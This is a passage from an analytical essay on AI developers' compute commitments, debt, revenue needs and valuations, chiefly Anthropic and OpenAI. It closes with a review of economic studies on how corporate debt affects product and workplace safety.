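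None of these totals exactly measures fixed compute obligations. About a quarter of Anthropic's $895.4 billion comes with termination rights or preconditions. Subtracting that leaves roughly $670 billion, a reasonable estimate of what Anthropic must pay if its suppliers deliver. OpenAI's $665 billion is close to this, but that figure is from March and may include contracts that OpenAI can cancel.

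### Anthropic's own borrowing and who would lose if it defaulted

Anthropic had borrowed little by the middle of 2026. Its debt on June 30 was $6.2 billion of convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reported no debt on the balance sheet on the same date, presumably because it didn't count the convertible notes.

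The company can borrow far more. In September a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley raised its credit line from about $3 billion to $15 billion. It may also issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to its suppliers, of which Broadcom would take up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

Other borrowing pays for Anthropic's chips without becoming Anthropic's debt. One example is the $35 billion chip-leasing deal known as Big Sky. Broadcom announced a similar deal worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its S-1. The lenders expect to be repaid from Anthropic's rent, and Broadcom has promised to absorb part of the loss if that rent stops.

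UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) explained how this promise works in the $63 billion deal. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders' recovery to $29 billion. The junior lenders, who agreed to be repaid last, would lose the other $11 billion unless they could recover it from Anthropic. Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion in all. An analyst at KBRA, a credit rating agency, warned that TPUs would be harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

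Interest rates on Big Sky's debt suggest how lenders see Anthropic. Lenders with Broadcom's guarantee receive 5.75%, while junior lenders, who depend on Anthropic for repayment, receive 8.5%. In June, KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, which many pension funds and insurers require before buying a company's bonds. The agency had limited information and had not seen the details of the convertible notes that Anthropic may sell to Broadcom. Bond managers now expect the larger agencies to rate Anthropic in the same range, and junior debt from its chip deals has traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

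Those lenders are worried about later years. Anthropic is very unlikely to default in the year to September 2027, when $70.7 billion is due. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit. It then sold shares at $83 each. Even at $74 a share, it had expected to keep $84.6 billion after fees, according to Observer, so it had well over $200 billion available.

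About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030. Roughly $70 billion of that is due in the first year, and the rest averages about $116 billion a year. About half of its total commitments fall due between 2031 and 2045.

### xAI, Google and Meta

xAI's position is unusual because its owner, SpaceX, sells computing to a competitor. In the prospectus passage that Willison reproduced, SpaceX explained that it was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data center while renting out some of its capacity. A single customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

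SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June and then borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds. All three major credit rating agencies rated the company investment grade, but the bonds fell as soon as trading began. If Anthropic cancelled, SpaceX would still owe its bondholders and would have to replace a large share of its revenue, perhaps by pushing Grok harder. It would also get back machines that it could use to train and run Grok.

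In November an unconfirmed summary of an analyst meeting circulated online, claiming the contract would not continue past mid-2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that he was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

Google and Meta pay for much of their computing with advertising revenue, and Google also earns money from its cloud business. Meta also sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, sold $17.5 billion in the United States the next month. But both companies can repay their bonds from businesses that don't depend on the next model launch.

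Meta has also used a separate financing vehicle. In October 2025 it announced that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of Hyperion, a $27 billion data center campus in Louisiana, while Meta would keep 20% and rent the site. The initial leases last four years, and Meta can extend them, so it can leave Hyperion earlier than Anthropic can leave Google or Amazon. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, however, it may have to compensate the owners for a fall in the campus's value, up to a cap.

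| Developer | Own debt | Fixed compute obligations | Part it can cancel | Cash | Who bears the loss on default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None (March 2026) | Up to about $665bn in purchase commitments | Not public | Not public | Suppliers, data center owners and their lenders |
| Anthropic | $6.2bn in convertible notes (June 2026) | Roughly $670bn of $895.4bn disclosed | SpaceXAI, up to $120.5bn; other deals under certain conditions | $146.6bn including credit lines (September 2026), before its share sale | Suppliers and junior lenders; Broadcom for up to about $43bn on one deal |
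| xAI | SpaceX sold $25bn of bonds (June 2026) | Uses SpaceX's own data centers | SpaceX can take back capacity rented to Anthropic on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX raised $75bn in its share sale | SpaceX's shareholders, then its bondholders |
| Google | Alphabet's bonds, including $17.5bn sold in November 2025 | Largely its own chips and data centers | Can slow its own building | Income from advertising and cloud | Alphabet's shareholders, then its bondholders |
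| Meta | Bonds, including $30bn sold in October 2025 | Own data centers and leases such as Hyperion | Hyperion after four years, with a possible payment | Income from advertising | Meta's shareholders and bondholders; Hyperion's outside investors |

### How a supplier's debt could affect a release date

Anthropic's reported contract terms cover payments, revenue and capacity, not launch dates. They show several ways the company could come under financial pressure, but any effect on when it releases a model or how long it tests one is an inference.

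Minimum payments are the best documented of these. CNA reported that Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon. A supplier that has borrowed to build data centers needs this income to repay its own lenders, so it may be unable to forgive a shortfall. But a late launch would not necessarily cause a shortfall. In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, and most of the rest went to training and research. As long as customers also want more than it can serve, the company can use its minimum capacity even if a particular model launches late.

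The Broadcom notes are tied more directly to revenue. If Anthropic had issued the full $42 billion and then missed the revenue conditions, the rise from 9% to 13% interest would cost it about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of notes, at the expense of the other shareholders. If executives expected to narrowly miss a revenue condition, and a new model would make up the difference, they would have a clear financial reason not to delay the model. Anthropic can avoid this by paying its rent from cash instead of issuing the notes, which its recent fundraising makes much easier.

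Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. This gives Anthropic a reason to take on capacity quickly. It would affect launches later, when Anthropic has to find uses or customers for that capacity.

Default clauses give suppliers power, but using it could be expensive. If Anthropic stopped paying rent on the Broadcom chips, Broadcom might owe billions to the lenders and would need to find another customer for the TPUs. It might well prefer to give Anthropic more time. In return, it could demand higher prices or a plan to raise revenue faster, which might affect a launch. There is no public evidence that any supplier has made such a demand.

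Anthropic's renegotiation with SpaceX is well documented, though it didn't arise from distress. The two companies signed and amended their agreements between May and October 2026, and the planned monthly payment rose from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion as Anthropic took more capacity. The right to cancel gives both sides some leverage. SpaceX could threaten to take back machines that Anthropic needs, but doing so would put about a third of SpaceX's own revenue at risk.

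Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders, so they profit when its valuation rises. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic shares, according to capefearadvisors. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public offering. These investors might want models released quickly, because model sales support both the share price and demand for computing.

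The cloud companies have limited formal power over Anthropic, however. Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic and has no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. According to Anthropic, the shares it has issued to its strategic partners mostly carry no votes. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. The cloud companies have more commercial power, because 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But they also develop competing models, so they would not always gain if Anthropic released and monetized its models faster. Anthropic warned investors that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

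A supplier could also refuse to provide new capacity. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argued that suppliers can demand long commitments for access to their infrastructure. A supplier with scarce chips might favour the developer whose revenue is growing fastest, and a developer that expected this would have a reason to keep launching products. This is also plausible but undocumented. The documented risk is to capacity Anthropic already uses. The company told investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to computing.

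Lenders can have a similar effect by refusing to finance the next data center. Nvidia and Broadcom have guaranteed billions of dollars of loans to companies that buy hardware and rent it to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. Bond investors would like developers to borrow in their own names instead. An investment-grade rating would give Anthropic access to a bond market of $8.6 trillion, compared with about $1.7 trillion for junk bonds. On its existing bank credit, moving from the lowest investment grade to an A rating would save it only about $75 million a year, even if it had drawn the full $15 billion. But the rating would matter a great deal to a company that planned to borrow tens of billions, giving it a reason to show lenders several years of rising revenue first.

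A supplier's financial trouble could also slow a developer down. If Lambda failed to secure its facility, Anthropic could get out of most of that contract but would have fewer machines for training models and serving customers. It might then launch later, or launch on time by using less of its remaining compute for testing.

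## How much revenue the commitments and valuations require

A developer defaults only if its revenue, its reserves and whatever it can raise together fall short of what it owes. The revenue needed to cover its compute bill is

required yearly revenue = yearly compute payments ÷ share of revenue that can go to compute

A developer can't spend all its revenue on compute because it also has to pay staff, resellers and other costs. If it can spend 55% of its revenue on compute and owes $55 million a year for it, it needs $100 million in annual revenue.

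### Anthropic's compute bill

According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, so compute spending equaled 55% of revenue. The $417 billion of signed agreements in its October prospectus would cost $41.7 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $76 billion a year. It was already close to that, since its third-quarter revenue, first reported as $16.8 billion, comes to about $67 billion over a full year. But the highest of the October estimates, $807 billion, would require about $147 billion a year on the same assumptions.

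Neither sum is spread evenly over time. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports that the agreements behind the $417 billion last from one to 20 years. Anthropic's November 10 filing raised its total commitments slightly, to $900.9 billion, and the part due by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total averages about $47 billion a year through 2045, which requires $85 billion of annual revenue. But between October 2027 and December 2030, payments average $117 billion a year, which requires $213 billion.

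The table gives the required yearly revenue if 40%, 55% or 70% of it can go to compute.

| Compute payments | Per year | At 40% | At 55% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $417bn spread over ten years | $42bn | $104bn | $76bn | $60bn |
| $807bn spread over ten years | $81bn | $202bn | $147bn | $115bn |
| Due October 2026 to September 2027 | $71bn | $177bn | $129bn | $101bn |
| Due October 2027 to December 2030 | $117bn | $293bn | $213bn | $167bn |
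| Due 2031 to 2045 | $30bn | $75bn | $54bn | $43bn |

The low figures in the last row are misleading, since Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts before 2031.

The 55% share may also not last. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic thinks its margins may shrink again as new machines arrive before the revenue they will support. If compute's share rose much, the company would have to draw on its reserves, because partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026. A compute share of 70% would leave about 11% for everything else, including most salaries.

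To bring in $129 billion in the year to September 2027, Anthropic would have to grow by about 9.5% a month from its September run rate of $71 billion. Its run rate grew by 14% in October, to $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Growth could therefore slow considerably and revenue would still cover the first year's bill. The new capacity should make some growth possible, as long as customers still want more than Anthropic can serve.

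Falling prices don't change the revenue Anthropic needs, but they raise the amount of work it must sell. After a 40% price cut, a developer has to sell 67% more to bring in the same revenue. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If customers' cost per task fell by as much across all its products, Anthropic would have to sell more than three times as many tasks to raise revenue from $67 billion to $129 billion. Part of the saving with Opus 5.5 came from greater efficiency, so each machine can also do more tasks, but this helps cover fixed compute obligations only if customers buy the extra work.

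Some of the existing revenue is also in doubt. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). At October's run rate, that is $4 billion to $6 billion a year. If Anthropic cut those customers off, it would lose that revenue and still owe its suppliers the same minimum.

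### How long Anthropic's reserves would last

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees, based on the share count in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A private sale raised another $26 billion. The total is about $237 billion, not counting bank credit or fourth-quarter spending.

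If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year and it kept spending 55% of that on compute, it would have about $45 billion a year for its suppliers and would take the rest of what it owes them from its reserves. It would draw $26 billion in the first year and then about $73 billion a year, so the reserves would last until the second half of 2030. If revenue fell by half and Anthropic cut its other costs in proportion, the reserves would last until about autumn 2029. Both estimates leave out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may spend under deals with no fixed dollar commitment, and its right to cancel its deal with SpaceXAI. Cancelling would save it a great deal.

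Anthropic doesn't appear to be using up these reserves yet. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reported that the third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects one or two profitable quarters and then more losses.

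At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. By its own forecasts, it should be able to pay in about nine cases out of ten. That estimate is only as reliable as the forecasts, and few companies have grown fast enough to provide a useful comparison.

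For the next few years, default is therefore too remote to give Anthropic's owners much reason to gamble on an early launch.

### OpenAI's planned and contracted spending

OpenAI's best-known total is its planned spending on compute and infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a July 2026 presentation prepared for a computing deal put this spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to the end of 2030. In February, OpenAI had told investors about $600 billion by 2030. Stan cautioned that the February figure covered "compute" and the July figure "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may reflect a different definition.

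The contracted amount is less certain. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The $665 billion of purchase commitments attributed to its accounts for March 2026 is questionable, because The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gave the same figure a month earlier for OpenAI's expected spending on training and running models through 2030. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have mistaken a forecast for a commitment.

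The table assumes that compute costs 55% of revenue, which is Anthropic's share, and spreads each sum over the five years from 2026 to 2030. It doesn't use OpenAI's share because OpenAI's costs were too high relative to its revenue. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion that year, spent $7.5 billion serving customers and paid Microsoft another $10.59 billion for research and development. Those two costs, probably mostly compute, came to 138% of revenue.

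| OpenAI's compute spending | Status | Per year | Revenue needed at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600bn | Target given to investors in February 2026 | $120bn | $218bn |
| $750bn | Commitments reported in December 2026 | $150bn | $273bn |
| $856bn | Plan of July 2026 | $171bn | $311bn |

OpenAI expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. If 55% of revenue went to compute, the 2027 figure would pay for $58 billion of it, about a third of the plan for an average year. Of these three years, only 2030 would bring in enough to cover an average year's plan. OpenAI therefore intends to rely for most of the decade on outside money, both from investors and from partners that build data centers and recover the cost later. If revenue grew more slowly than expected, OpenAI could scale back whatever part of the $856 billion it has not signed for. Whether it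 could also scale back the contracted part would depend on terms that outsiders cannot see.

### OpenAI's two run rates

In late September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had ended September close to $50 billion, and by December the figure was $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to OpenAI, says the higher figure counted partners' gross revenue. If a cloud company sold $100 of access to OpenAI's models and passed on $20, a gross count would include $100 and a net count only $20.

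OpenAI's figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. It had not grown for two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, implying an outlook of about $62 billion. Freedom Bunker also said that OpenAI had responded to the October correction by promising at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is not directly comparable. Anthropic records resellers' cut as a marketing expense, which suggests that its revenue includes sales through partners before they take their share. Subtracting all partner fees and marketing, which equal 19% of revenue, would lower its run rate to about $66 billion. Anthropic is probably still ahead on a similar basis, but by less than in the headline figures.

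OpenAI has grown quickly but missed some of the very high targets it set. It ended 2025 with fewer than the one billion weekly users it wanted, and in April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had fallen short on both users and revenue. However, its 2025 revenue slightly beat its forecast, and it expected $36 billion for 2026, up from the $30 billion it forecast in February.

The people who spoke to the Journal blamed much of the autumn stall on GPT-6.2, which users liked far less than they had liked GPT-6 in September. Data on business customers suggest that falling prices also contributed. Many of these customers pay by the token, a small piece of text. According to Freedom Bunker, the average price that customers of the payments company Ramp paid OpenAI fell from about $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.42. At the lower price, OpenAI must sell 2.7 times as many tokens to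 earn the same amount, but Ramp's measure of usage had fallen about 8% from its September peak. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and subscriptions may have held up better.

Freedom Bunker conceded that OpenAI probably still makes money on each token at that price, because Goldman Sachs estimates that producing a million tokens on modern chips costs well under $0.42. The difficulty is paying for capacity that customers don't use.

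Financial pressure can encourage quick releases, but it also gives a developer an incentive to make sure a model is good before launching it. In the GPT-6.2 episode, OpenAI had a new model on the market and its revenue still didn't grow. This incentive applies to faults that customers notice, so a model that is excellent at coding could still sell well despite weak safeguards against misuse.

### OpenAI's cash burn and reserves

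OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn have mostly risen. The first three rows come from The Decoder, and the last comes from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8bn | $20bn |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17bn | $35bn |
| February 2026 | $25bn | $57bn |
| December 2026 | $45bn | $40bn |

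The total for the two years rose only slightly between the last two forecasts, from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI spent more than planned in 2026 and expects to make up for it in 2027, when it predicts revenue will triple. Revenue would have to grow by almost 12% every month of the year to reach $105 billion from a run rate of $50 billion in January.

In its July presentation, OpenAI projected a cumulative cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan noted that this was an improvement on the $305 billion it had projected in May. But it was much worse than the February forecast, whose yearly figures add up to about $179 billion after subtracting the positive cash flow expected in 2030.

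OpenAI said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash or easily sold investments, the company would have roughly $115 billion left at the start of 2027, enough to last almost three years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2027. But if revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027 and OpenAI didn't reduce its costs, it would burn about $95 billion and finish the year with around $20 billion. If Anthropic's revenue also stopped growing, it could pay its bills until 2030.

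OpenAI could slow its spending well before then, and its costs would be somewhat lower if it served fewer customers than expected. But it needs to raise money even if the forecasts are right. Subtracting the 2026 and 2027 burn from the July total leaves $193 billion of burn over the following three years. OpenAI would have reserves of about $75 billion at the end of 2027, so it would need close to $120 billion more. In the worked examples from economic theory, a developer that could pay all its current bills might still prefer an early release because new funding depended on it. OpenAI's situation is closer to that case than Anthropic's is.

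### The revenue that share prices imply

Shareholders make a separate demand, which depends on the price they paid.

Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted shares, whose holders will also have a claim on profits, and $1.1 trillion without them. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). They later fell below the offer price for a time, but by early December they were 45% above it.

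PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to support an earlier valuation of $965 billion. The estimate used a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. Gross profit would be about $175 billion with either the lower revenue and higher margin or the higher revenue and lower margin.

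Anthropic's prospectus later suggested a better margin. In the first half of 2026, the company kept about 66% of its revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. The table scales PitchBook's gross profit in proportion to each valuation. This method is crude because it assumes investors want the same return from both companies and expect the same growth after 2030.

| Valuation | Gross profit needed in 2030 | Revenue at a 45% margin | Revenue at a 66% margin |
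|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before its flotation, $965bn | $175bn | $389bn | $265bn |
| Anthropic at its offer price, $1.5tn | $272bn | $604bn | $412bn |
| Anthropic at its first-day opening, $2tn | $363bn | $806bn | $549bn |
| OpenAI's latest round, $1.25tn | $227bn | $504bn | $343bn |

Anthropic needs about $213 billion a year in revenue late in the decade to meet its contracts, while its offer price implies at least $400 billion. It could therefore pay every supplier on time and still disappoint its shareholders. With $237 billion in hand, it doesn't need to sell more shares soon, so a lower share price would mainly hurt existing shareholders and employees paid in stock.

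OpenAI's forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 would roughly support its valuation, but only with a margin near 66%. The company told investors to expect margins between 52% and 67% in the coming years. At its 2025 margin of 33%, it would need almost $690 billion in revenue to support the same valuation.

### OpenAI's funding round and delayed listing

Investors became harder to persuade when OpenAI's growth slowed. The company had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it sought new money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but at the end of October it cut the round by $10 billion and lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. In early December it was still struggling to close the round, according to Freedom Bunker. Investors told the Journal that they had grown more worried about its finances.

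The lower valuation costs OpenAI's owners little by itself. Selling $20 billion of shares at $1.25 trillion means giving up 1.6% of the company, compared with 1.4% at the higher valuation. Failing to close a round would matter much more, because OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion the next year.

OpenAI also postponed its IPO. It had filed confidentially in June, a week after Anthropic, and now expects to list in 2027 at the earliest. Sam Altman, its chief executive, attributed the delay to safety concerns. But its run rate was also corrected in October, from $70 billion to $50 billion, which would give any company a reason not to publish its accounts soon afterwards. Both may have contributed to the delay, but the public record doesn't show how much each did.

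*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses when asked about the stall. Waiting until 2027 gives those businesses time to grow. It also makes the revenue OpenAI reports over the next few quarters unusually important, because investors will use it to price the shares. In Stein's model, managers in this position favour whatever raises current sales and cut spending that outsiders can't see.

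## Statistical studies of debt and product safety in other industries

Economists have tested the link between finance and safety in industries where failures are common enough to count. They have studied recalls of cars and food, empty supermarket shelves, late flights, factory injuries and deaths in nursing homes. Most studies found more failures at companies that were short of money or under pressure from investors. But results for airline accidents are mixed, and injuries fell after one kind of debt-financed takeover.

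Companies with more debt might sell more faulty products even if the debt didn't cause the faults. Careless managers might both borrow too much and sell faulty products, and a company whose products keep failing loses sales and may have to borrow. A simple comparison of indebted and debt-free companies is therefore weak evidence that debt makes products less safe. The better studies use financial trouble that a company's own managers didn't cause, or compare the same workplace in financially good and bad years.

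### Product recalls

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) tested the link between debt and product safety most directly, in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*. They found that companies with higher leverage, or a greater likelihood of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls.

An earlier, preliminary paper by the same economists, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), used data on 816 recalls that publicly traded companies announced between 2006 and 2010. The recalls covered cars, food, drugs, medical devices and general consumer goods, and the data came from the three US agencies that regulate them. Recalls were more likely at companies with higher leverage, a higher likelihood of distress or more difficulty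 raising money.

The 2017 study went further, using two events that each reduced cash flow across an industry and weren't caused by any single company's managers. If every toymaker loses a tenth of its cash flow, one with little debt can absorb the loss, while one with heavy debt must find savings to pay its lenders. If recalls then rise mainly at the indebted toymaker, long-standing carelessness is a poor explanation, because any careless managers were there before the shock. It isn't ruled out entirely, since careless managers may also cope worse with a shock.

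Kini and colleagues also used the financial crisis that began in 2007 as a test, and found that companies with more debt due at its onset had more recalls. To illustrate the method, suppose two carmakers each borrowed $1 billion years earlier, and one must repay just as banks stop lending while the other has until 2012. If the yearly chance of a recall rises from 10% to 16% at the first carmaker and from 10% to 12% at the second, the crisis itself explains 2 percentage points of the first carmaker's rise and the early repayment date explains the other 4. Of all their results, this one is the most relevant to compute contracts, because it concerns a payment that falls due at a bad time.

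Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, however. A recall happens only after someone finds the fault, and a company short of cash may put off looking for it, so recall counts may understate the effect of debt. A recall can also come years after the faulty part left the factory, so one in 2008 might result from cost-cutting that year or from a mistake in 2005.

In the preliminary paper, a company's shares lost an average of 1.72% of their value around the announcement of a recall, or about $286 million. Its sales then fell compared with those of similar companies. At Anthropic's offer valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1.72% loss would be about $26 billion. That is a large loss, but a much weaker restraint than the one in the earlier worked example, where a failed launch destroyed all of a developer's future business.

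Kini and colleagues also found fewer recalls at companies with more "dedicated" institutional investors, who typically hold large stakes for a long time. They found more recalls where the chief executive earned much more than the executives one level down, a gap that gives those executives a strong incentive to compete for the top job. Pressure from shareholders therefore probably depends on who the shareholders are and how a company rewards its managers.

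### Supermarkets, airlines and exporters

Supermarkets show more clearly how companies save money after borrowing, because economists can measure missing products every month. In *Running on Empty*, Matsa (2011) used the records behind the US consumer price index, which government staff compile by visiting shops to check the prices of particular products. These records also show when a product is missing. Matsa combined them with data on supermarkets' borrowing and found that chains that borrowed heavily ran out of products 8% to 9% more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011). A shop that had lacked 50 of every 1,000 products would now lack about 54.

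The supermarket chain Safeway took out several loans in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. The cut saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimated that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million. Kellogg Insight describes the loss as more than three times the saving, which is a valid comparison only if both figures are annual. Either way, the indebted company gave up later sales to get cash sooner, as the reputation models predict.

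Matsa's study separates the effects of debt from those of bad management less completely than the crisis test does. Heavy borrowing often accompanies a takeover, which can bring in new managers who would have cut stocks anyway. But a chain can restock its shelves within days, so earlier mistakes are unlikely to explain a lasting increase in shortages after it borrows.

Matsa also found that competition had the opposite effect from heavy borrowing. In *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011), stores facing more competition ran out of products less often. When Wal-Mart arrived, shortages at competing stores fell by about a third, a much larger change than the one that followed heavy borrowing. Kini and colleagues' recall data fit this pattern, since companies with larger market shares had more recalls.

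This is some evidence against the claim that competition makes AI developers careless, but AI may differ from shops in what customers can see. A shopper who can't find ketchup notices immediately and can go elsewhere, so a nearby rival gives the shop a reason to fill its shelves. Customers can't check an AI model's safety testing as easily, so competition could improve the model's visible qualities and still leave less time for its safety tests.

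*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing* (2013), by Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios, compares lost luggage, punctuality and fares at airlines in financial distress and in bankruptcy. Service got worse when airlines were in distress, but it was better in bankruptcy than in distress. An American airline in bankruptcy can usually keep flying while a court holds off its creditors, so this pattern suggests that the pressure to make payments caused some of the decline in service.

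Service may also have improved because bankrupt airlines often drop routes, and a smaller timetable is easier to keep. Phillips and Sertsios adjusted statistically for the possibility that poor service causes financial distress. They also found that distressed airlines cut their fares, probably to bring in customers and cash quickly. Financial trouble can therefore lead a company to lower its prices as well as to raise them.

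Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) examined more than 120,000 export flows from 6,229 French companies in six product categories. Companies with more debt relative to their assets exported lower-quality goods, even after the economists allowed for lasting differences between companies and for reverse causation. But this held only for companies without enough internal resources to pay their current expenses, which supports the theoretical point that cash can cancel the effect of debt. The economists estimated quality statistically and did not observe accidents, so the result is limited evidence about danger.

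### Injuries at work

Workplace injuries are easier to study than faulty products because they are frequent and American employers have to record them. Workplace safety is also more like AI testing in one respect, because outsiders can rarely see how much a company spends on it.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rose with leverage and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. Bad management doesn't easily explain the fall, because an unexpected gain doesn't change who manages the company. The fall suggests that some companies had wanted to spend more on safety but couldn't afford to.

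*The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), an earlier draft of the study, compares each workplace with itself over time. A warehouse with a permanently careless manager has many injuries whether its owner's debts are high or low, so the manager can't explain a change between years. But a careless manager who arrives in the same year as the debt could explain such a change, so the study also uses changes in cash flow. Those changes had an especially large effect on injuries at companies with more debt.

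Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value fell substantially as its injury rate rose, so shareholders seem to have lost from the lack of safety spending too. This is consistent with Myers's theory of passed-up investment, but a shortage of cash would produce the same result.

Lenders can add to the pressure directly. A loan agreement usually contains covenants, which are conditions such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, its lenders have the right to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more workplace injuries and illnesses after such breaches, and attributes the increase to the cost-cutting that lenders then demand. Earlier research had focused on the benefits of lenders' supervision.

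Companies that break covenants are usually in some trouble already, so a fair test must compare them with companies in similar trouble that narrowly avoided doing so. The finding is still relevant to AI contracts that contain financial conditions. However, Anthropic's Broadcom notes are not known to give Broadcom any say over Anthropic's spending, even if Anthropic misses the revenue conditions.

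*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used movements in world metal prices, which are largely outside a single mine's control, to study safety in American mines. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, even though the mines had more money. In a later version of the paper, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explained that a price rise gives a mine more cash for safety but also makes each hour of lost production more expensive. If a mine that earns $1 million a day stops for a day to repair a tunnel, it loses $1 million in sales. After a 50% rise in the metal price, the same repair costs it $1.5 million in sales.

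Charles and colleagues also found that injuries fell after shocks that increased a mine's cash flow without making extra production more valuable. A shortage of money therefore affected safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw had found, but the incentive to produce more during a boom usually mattered more. An AI developer with plenty of cash and more customers than it can serve is in a similar position to a mine during a boom, so it would still have reasons to hurry even if it had no debt.

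### Earnings targets and private owners

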